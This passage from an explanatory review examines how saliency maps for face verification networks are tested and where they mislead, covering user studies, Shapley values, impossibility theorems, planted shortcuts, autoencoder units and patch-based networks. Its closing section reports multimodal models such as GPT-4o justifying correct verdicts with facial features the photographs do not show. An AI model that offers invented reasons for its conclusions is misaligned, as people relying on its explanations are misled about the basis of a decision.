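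The timing of the advice also affects how often people follow it. In these later experiments, Kokje and colleagues either let people request advice or showed it only when their first answer contradicted the system. Neither approach changed overall accuracy significantly. People who had already answered were less likely to follow the system, which protected them from some wrong advice but also led them to reject more correct advice. People who requested advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically. A study of saliency maps could record each person's answer before showing the map, to find out whether the map leads people to correct mistakes or abandon correct answers.

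### Colours and smoothing

The same saliency values can look very different depending on how they are displayed, so a user study tests the display together with the method. On the usual scale, blue marks unimportant pixels. In the maps that John and colleagues use to compare methods, black is neutral and blue means that a pixel counts against the result. A blue cheek could therefore mean that the cheek makes no difference or that it counts against a match, depending on the scale. Red can also be misread, because Kokje and colleagues displayed "match" in green and "mismatch" in red, while similarity maps often use red for the areas that favour a match. A reviewer who sees both kinds of map on one screen could easily mistake a red nose that favours a match for evidence of a mismatch.

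Rescaling each map separately can also remove useful information. In the lookalike examples from Lu and colleagues, CorrRISE produced fainter maps than it did for genuine pairs, so a reviewer might learn to be suspicious of faint maps. If the software stretches every map across the full range from blue to deep red, this clue disappears. A fixed colour scale for all pairs would preserve it.

John and colleagues report that LRP usually highlights all facial features about equally, and that the many separate areas make its maps difficult to interpret. Blurring would merge these areas and make the maps look simpler. FAME and Grad-CAM both produce smooth maps, so viewers who prefer them to a speckled gradient map may just prefer smooth pictures. To check this, a tester could blur the gradient map to the same degree before asking viewers which map they prefer. The tester would then have to repeat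 the deletion test on the blurred map, since blurring changes which pixels rank highest.

Reviewers also need to see the faces, and a strong overlay can hide details an examiner would want to compare, such as a scar or the outline of a nostril. If people match faces less accurately with a map laid over the photographs, it may be because the colours hide these details. Showing the untouched photographs beside the map would avoid this problem.

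### Whether preference predicts performance

The most direct way to find out whether people perform best with the maps they prefer is to have the same participants rate several kinds of map and then use them. None of the preference studies described above had participants use the maps. The nearest evidence comes from the similarity percentages, which made people more certain and slightly more accurate. People didn't rate the advice as more useful or report more confidence when asked at the end of a block, so their opinions of the display were a poor guide to its effects.

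A decision study of saliency maps could compare four conditions: no advice, the system's decision alone, the decision with its real map, and, as a placebo, the decision with a map from another image pair. If the mismatched map makes people agree with the system as often as the real map does, they are responding to the presence of a map and not to what it shows. If only the real map helps people overrule wrong decisions, it must contain information they can use.

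Such a study needs many participants, because good systems make few errors. In the experiment with similarity percentages, each person saw only six wrong predictions in each condition, so catching one more would raise that person's score by 17 percentage points. Adding more errors would make the system seem less reliable, and people would rely on it less. Kokje and colleagues report that participants in an experiment by Carragher and Hancock relied more on the better of two systems even when nobody had told them how accurate the systems were. Recruiting more people and giving them different pairs is safer, and it also keeps the result from depending on a few unusual faces.

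Laboratory studies often use equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, but impostors are rare at a border. When Kokje and colleagues reduced the share of impostor pairs from 50 per cent to 10 or 5 per cent, accuracy didn't change significantly, but people became more inclined to answer "match". A similarity map might strengthen this tendency by drawing attention to what the faces have in common.

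The participants should also resemble the people who will use the maps. Students and online volunteers can stand in for some professionals, since earlier research found that passport officers were not necessarily better at matching faces than the general public. They are a poor substitute for forensic examiners, who do outperform untrained people and compare features systematically. An examiner might use a map to decide which feature to check again, while a volunteer might take it as confirmation. The volunteers' mistakes also had no real consequences, such as someone missing a flight or coming under suspicion, and Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that this may make people agree with a system more readily.

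## What a saliency map leaves unknown about the system

A saliency map that marks the eyes in red does not show that the system recognises people by their eyes, even if the map has passed every test so far. An examiner who draws that conclusion assumes that the network uses some property of the eyes themselves, that it would do worse without them, that the effect was large enough to matter to the decision, and that the result would be the same for other people's photographs. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the map is perfectly faithful.

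### A place on the face, not a property

A saliency map marks regions of a photograph but doesn't show which properties of those regions the network uses. If the map highlights the eyes, the network may be comparing the shape of the eyelids, the colour of the irises, the distance between the eyes, or spectacle frames. If it relies on the frames, it may reject its user when they change glasses and accept a stranger wearing the same frames. Covering the eyes can't show which property the network uses because it removes all four at once. A sharper map wouldn't help much either, since the pixels of the iris show its colour and their position also shows the spacing of the eyes.

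A tester can separate the effects of properties in the same region by changing one property at a time. In the invented pair from the opening section, covering the eyes lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.35. If recolouring the irises lowers it only to 0.61, while removing the frames lowers it to 0.41, most of the effect comes from the frames. The map would look the same if most of the effect came from the irises.

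The meaning of a marked region also depends on the question being asked. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish pointwise questions ("Why husky?") from contrastive ones ("Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and questions about a single class from questions about a group, such as dogs. A beard might explain why a network gives two men a high similarity score, but not why it scores one bearded man as a closer match than another.

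Ordinary deletion tests answer only the pointwise question. For a map that is supposed to explain why a classifier preferred class $B$ to class $A$, Elisha and colleagues remove the marked pixels in steps of 10 per cent and track the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the image without the top share $\alpha$ of marked pixels, and a high value means removing them favours $A$. This measure was designed for object classifiers. For faces, a tester could use the lookalike's similarity score minus the true match's score. In the opening section's lookalike example, the nose is the best answer to the contrastive question by that measure.

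### When either of two regions is enough

Suppose a network gives a pair of faces a similarity score of 0.6 if the eyes or the nose are visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Covering only the eyes or only the nose leaves the score at 0.6. A method that removes one region at a time therefore assigns both an importance of 0, although the network needs at least one of them to match the faces.

Shapley values avoid this by averaging over the orders in which the regions could appear. If the eyes appear first, they raise the score from 0.1 to 0.6, a contribution of 0.5. If they appear after the nose, they add nothing. The average is

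$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6-0.6) = 0.25$$

and the nose gets 0.25 by the same calculation. But two quite different networks would earn the same credits. In one, each region adds 0.25 to the score independently. In the other, the score is 0.6 only if both regions are visible, and 0.1 otherwise.

| Network | Score with sunglasses | Credit from removing one region | Shapley value | Correlation with visibility |
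|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Each region adds its share | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Both regions are necessary | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the first network accepts a man in sunglasses and the other two reject him, but the Shapley values are identical. The last column shows what a method like CorrRISE would measure if its masks hid each region half the time. This measurement can't distinguish the first network from the third.

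Greedy removal, which Doh and colleagues use, can also fail here. It might stop immediately on the first network, because removing any one region does not lower the score. A tester therefore has to cover regions in pairs as well. This is practical with 13 regions, which form only 78 pairs, but testing pairs would still miss a third region that could replace the other two.

A Shapley value of 0 doesn't prove that a region is irrelevant. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a feature essential to the prediction gets 0 while an irrelevant one gets the largest value. Invented scores can illustrate the first effect. Suppose a pair of faces scores 0.30 with the eyes and nose hidden, 0.05 with only the eyes visible, 0.35 with only the nose visible, and 0.60 with both visible. The eyes contribute −0.25 if they are revealed first and +0.25 if they are revealed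 second, so their Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. But covering only the eyes lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.35, and the system rejects the pair.

Real faces contain a lot of duplicate evidence. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks on small patches of the face. Networks trained on two adjacent, non-overlapping patches, each a sixteenth of the crop, reached 98.3 and 98.8 per cent accuracy on LFW, against 99.8 per cent for the whole face. On Eclipse, a harder collection with changes in lighting, the same two positions gave about 70 per cent, against 84 for the whole face. These results show how much information each patch holds, not that one network would use the patches interchangeably. But they suggest that redundancy most limits what a saliency map can show about the system on easy pairs, where almost any part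 of the face is enough.

### How close the decision was

Rescaling each map to its own maximum hides how large the effects are, as the opening section showed, and whether any of them could have changed the decision. The three invented pairs below produce identical rescaled maps. The threshold is 0.40, the margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, and the last three columns show each region's drop in score divided by that margin.

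| Score | Margin | Drop for eyes, nose, mouth | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.27, 0.12, 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.027, 0.012, 0.004 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.027, 0.012, 0.004 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

A value above 1 means that covering the region would reverse the decision. The eyes have a value above 1 in the first pair, no region does in the second, and the eyes and the nose each do in the third. A program could colour the map by this ratio, or print the score and the threshold beside the map.

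Readers need the threshold as well as the score to know the system's decision, because thresholds differ between networks. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues) uses 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.20 for SwinFace, a transformer-based face recognition network. AdaFace would therefore reject a pair of faces that scored 0.23, while SwinFace would accept a pair with the same score.

### From one pair to groups of people

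Saliency maps can't show whether a system makes more errors for some groups than for others. Suppose that impostor pairs score 0.05 on average in one group and 0.10 in another, and that scores in both groups are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.40, the system falsely accepts about 2 in 10,000 impostor pairs from the first group and 13 in 10,000 from the second. The maps could mark the eyes and nose in both groups, and averaging thousands of them wouldn't reveal the difference in error rates.

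Measuring a system's error rate requires counting its errors. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, does this for multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and can be prompted for a similarity score. It reports error rates for each demographic group, including how many genuine pairs a model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of impostor pairs. To be 95 per cent confident that a group's false acceptance rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent impostor pairs from that group with no false acceptances.

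### What the impossibility theorems prove

So far, the examples have shown that particular maps can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something more general about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image:

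$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$ and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, every feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

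The theorem concerns attempts to learn how the output responds when one feature changes within a small range. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black pixel usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the range with simple two-piece linear functions outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

Under these assumptions, take any two descriptions of the local behaviour, such as "the score rises" and "the score stays flat", and any rule for choosing between them from the map. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the first and the second description are true. Then

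$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for both. So without further knowledge of the model, the map can't guarantee better answers than chance.

An example with a single pixel shows why. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black (0), so completeness forces its saliency value to be $f(0.5) - f(0)$. In these three invented networks, the score changes linearly between the brightness levels shown.

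| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first two networks get the same value, but only the second reacts to a small change in brightness. The first and third behave identically near 0.5 but get different values. The map mixes each network's behaviour near the photograph with its behaviour far from it, at black.

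The theorem therefore shows that two common readings of integrated gradients and SHAP don't always hold. A positive value doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a value of 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the output is independent of the feature. The theorem doesn't cover CorrRISE, Grad-CAM or FGGB, whose pixel values don't add up to a difference in score. It also doesn't directly cover regions that are either visible or hidden, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. Methods outside the theorem's scope may still be unreliable, and the sunglasses example shows how Shapley values can be misleading with only two regions.

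*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that a different conflict arises when features carry nearly the same information. Suppose one of two equally accurate networks relies more on the left eyebrow and the other more on the right. A faithful ranking puts the left eyebrow first for one network and the right first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. Ranking the two eyebrows as tied is the only way to avoid this conflict.

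### How far the theorems apply in practice

The theorem establishes a worst case from a single pair of models, and that case may never occur in face networks trained on millions of photographs. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure in the data or the training could help, and they look for such an effect in two ways. The first is a proof for a very simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random value of $a$. It shows that the sign of a complete and linear method's value disagrees with the sign of the true slope between a quarter and a half of the time.

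They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and computed maps for 20 examples per network. On the three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10), every method they tried performed close to random guessing, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem doesn't apply. On tabular data, such as credit applications, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance.

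The image result is limited evidence against face maps because the networks were small and the test evaluated single pixels, whereas someone reading a face map wants to know about regions such as an eye or a mouth. A map might rank neighbouring pixels almost at random and still identify the right region.

A more constructive reply is to group features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can succeed. In the first network of the sunglasses example, a grouped explanation could assign 0.50 to "eyes or nose" without giving either region a separate share. However, it is hard to choose the groups before knowing how the network combines the features.

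*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the set of functions the model could be. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. The paper also gives conditions under which explanations become informative, so the value of a saliency map depends on how much someone can safely assume about the network. Smoothness, for instance, would have to be measured rather than inferred from the map.

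Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend asking the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random changes of one feature within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations give 92 per cent. For ten pixels that can change together, exceeding 90 per cent is calculated to take about 20,000 evaluations, and this number grows exponentially as pixels are added. A tester can't search a whole photograph in this way, but can check a specific suspicion with little computation, for example by repainting a watermark and recomputing the score.

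### Looking for a shortcut

Such a watermark could be a shortcut, a feature that went with the right answer in the training photographs without being part of the face. Trying to expose shortcuts is one of the main reasons for making saliency maps. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether saliency methods could identify the pixels that influence a model's output. They varied the brightness of each sampled pixel by up to 10 per cent of the full range, and counted the pixel as influential if the output varied more than it did for 80 per cent of comparable changes. None of the methods identified the influential pixels much better than chance. But the researchers didn't plant a shortcut, and a watermark should be easier to find because it covers many adjacent pixels.

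Huber and colleagues pasted patches from other photographs into LFW face images, and xFace's maps located the patches much faster than random selection did. This shows that a map can locate misleading facial evidence. Because the network hadn't learned to rely on these patches, the result doesn't show that a map can expose a cue the network learned to rely on in training.

A more direct test would plant the shortcut before training. The tester could add a small grey square to every photograph of half the people in the training set, then train one network on this altered set and another on clean images. The tester would then confirm that adding the square to both photographs of an impostor pair raises only the first network's score. If it does, the maps should mark the square only for the first network. Reviewers who don't know about the square should also look at the maps, because a flaw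 is much easier to find when someone has already described it.

### Editing one attribute

Rot and colleagues tested five real attributes by editing photographs, changing as little else as the editing allowed. They removed a bindi, the dot that many Indian women wear on the forehead, from 62 photographs, and made each of the other edits to 16. The table gives the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited photographs, with its standard deviation. The last column shows the average activity, before and after the edit, of a unit they believe responds to the attribute.

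| Edit | Similarity to the original | Activity of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses removed | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.002 |
| Hair added to bald men | 0.75 ± 0.08 | 0.47 → 0.02 |
| Beard removed | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 1.67 → 0.00 |
| Baseball cap removed | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 1.52 → 0.00 |
| Bindi removed | 0.58 ± 0.21 | 1.73 → 0.39 |

An unedited copy would score 1, so removing a small dot lowered the score by 0.42 on average. A saliency map could only have marked the forehead. The edit is much more specific, and suggests that AdaFace gives considerable weight to something a person can take off.

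Rot and colleagues conclude that the network still recognises the edited faces, because the average scores are above its threshold. But the standard deviations are so large that some individual photographs may score below it. If the bindi scores were normally distributed, about 6 per cent would fall below AdaFace's threshold of 0.25.

The edits also have no control. Repainting an equally large area of plain forehead would show how much of the drop comes from traces of the editing. The figures for different attributes aren't directly comparable either, since the bindi and cap results come from AdaFace and the eyeglasses result from SwinFace. Each photograph was also compared with an edited copy of itself. In a real pair, the second photograph differs in many other ways, so losing the bindi could matter more or less.

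More generally, edits test only what somebody has thought to test. A map can still suggest where to start. If it is unexpectedly red over the forehead, a tester might try removing the bindi.

### Units inside the network

FaceMINT is a software library for finding such attributes in a model's embeddings. Each of the 512 numbers in an embedding mixes many kinds of information, and Rot and colleagues found none of them interpretable on its own. They therefore trained small additional networks called sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an embedding as 65,536 numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the original embedding from them. Each of the new numbers, or units, ideally represents one recognisable attribute.

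To interpret a unit, they found the photographs that activated it most, and two examiners looked for something these had in common. They examined 200 units from each autoencoder, chosen from those that responded to a moderate number of photographs and to more than one person. Relatively few had an obvious meaning. The 16 they present include units for infants, baseball caps, eyeglasses, "young male Asians" and "bald white men". The last two suggest that embeddings contain demographic information, but don't show whether the system makes more mistakes for these groups.

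They also asked 89 people what the photographs for 11 of the units had in common. Nearly everyone recognised infants (98 per cent) and older men with beards (98 per cent), but few recognised squinting (25 per cent), red cheeks (19 per cent) or large foreheads (17 per cent). Even a label that many people agree on can be incomplete. The 256 photographs that most activated the bindi unit showed only 41 people, and 92 of the photographs showed the same woman, so the unit may partly respond to her face.

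The edits confirm that the units react to the attributes, since removing a beard switched off the beard unit. Rot and colleagues also argue that the edits left the other units active, because the number of active units barely changed. But units can change in strength without switching off. In that autoencoder, about 941 units are active for a typical face, with an average activity of about 1.9. The beard unit's activity of 1.67 is ordinary, so its loss alone is unlikely to have lowered the similarity from 1 to 0.73, and many other units must have changed too.

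The autoencoder is also an addition to the system and plays no part in its decisions. A unit that responds to beards shows that the embedding contains information about beards, but not how much that information affects a particular match. A stronger test would keep the photograph unchanged, set the beard unit to zero, rebuild the embedding and recompute the similarity score.

### Networks that add up patches

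Instead of explaining an existing network, Ozturk and colleagues built one whose score can be taken apart. RRFNet, the network in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, processes each patch of a face separately and averages the results. If $f_i^A$ is the list of numbers for patch $i$ of image A, the similarity score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^A}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^B\cdot f_j^B}}$$

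The system compares every patch of one face with every patch of the other. One version uses 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 1,089 comparisons, and another uses five patches of 56 by 56 pixels. The contributions in the numerator form the saliency map, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

This costs no accuracy. Over seven test collections, the version with large patches averaged between 95.5 and 95.7 per cent, depending on the training settings, and the version with small patches between 95.0 and 95.2. ArcFace, trained on the same data, averaged 95.1. The price is computing time:

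| | Training time | Time to compare a pair |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, no map | 17 hours | 0.11 s |
| ArcFace with an xFace map | 17 hours | 61 s |
| RRFNet, large patches | 49 hours | 0.21 s |
| RRFNet, small patches | 81 hours | 0.29 s |

RRFNet's maps also had better deletion and insertion scores than xFace's, but that comparison is less informative because the xFace maps explain a different network, ArcFace. The difference in scores could come from how the two networks react to missing pixels rather than from the quality of the maps.

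The contributions are not quite as independent as the sum suggests, since the denominator depends on all the patches. For example, if image A has two patches with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both patches of image B are (1, 0), the score is $2/(2\sqrt{2})$, or 0.71. The second patch of A contributes 0 to the numerator, so the map leaves it blank, but removing that patch would raise the score by 0.29, to 1.

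The map also doesn't show what the network used within a patch, such as the shape of an eye or a spectacle frame, and a patch of 56 by 56 pixels covers a quarter of the crop. If an eye patch in one photograph matches a cheek patch in the other, it isn't clear what feature they share. RRFNet's sums explain only RRFNet, so an organisation that uses another system would have to replace it with RRFNet to get this kind of explanation.

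### Explanations in words

A written explanation could in principle name the property that a saliency map leaves open, and multimodal models such as GPT-4o can compare two faces in writing. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 pairs from IJB-S, a collection that includes surveillance images and extreme poses. Even when the verdict was right, the explanations frequently cited features that the photographs didn't support. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a profile with a frontal view, but justified the match with features such as the hairline and ears, which Sony and colleagues mark as impossible to verify. They don't report how often this happened.

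Giving the models information from face recognition networks improved their verdicts more reliably than their reasons. Given similarity scores, GPT-4o classified 69.0 per cent of genuine pairs and 76.9 per cent of impostor pairs correctly. When it was also given the networks' decisions, these figures rose to 75.1 and 98.6 per cent. A commercial face recognition system, which gives no reasons, classified 99.69 and 100 per cent correctly.

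To measure the strength of an explanation, Sony and colleagues first had GPT-4o explain 13,200 other pairs after telling it the right answer. They turned the texts into lists of numbers and modelled how these were distributed for genuine pairs, $P_0$, and impostor pairs, $P_1$. A new explanation $z$ then gets the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{P_0(z)}{P_1(z)}$$

A high ratio means that the text reads like an explanation of a genuine pair. Sony and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't mean the features described are visible in the photographs. "The ears have the same shape" would count in favour of a match even if hair covered the ears in both photographs.

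*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025), by the same three researchers and a colleague, was more favourable. It reports that GPT-4o's explanations agreed well with human analysis and were often accurate even on pairs that AdaFace got wrong. The wording of the request mattered a lot, and simply asking GPT-4o to examine the two images worked best.

GPT-4o can describe two faces accurately without explaining AdaFace's decision, because it receives the photographs and perhaps a score, but none of AdaFace's calculations. If AdaFace accepts two strangers as the same person, for example, a correct list of the differences between their faces doesn't show why AdaFace accepted them. A newer model might invent fewer facial features, but it would have the same limitation.

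A simple test would be to show the multimodal model the same pair of faces twice, once with the network's real decision and once with the opposite one. If it writes an equally confident explanation each time, calling the nose similar in one and different in the other, its reasons come from the verdict it was given.
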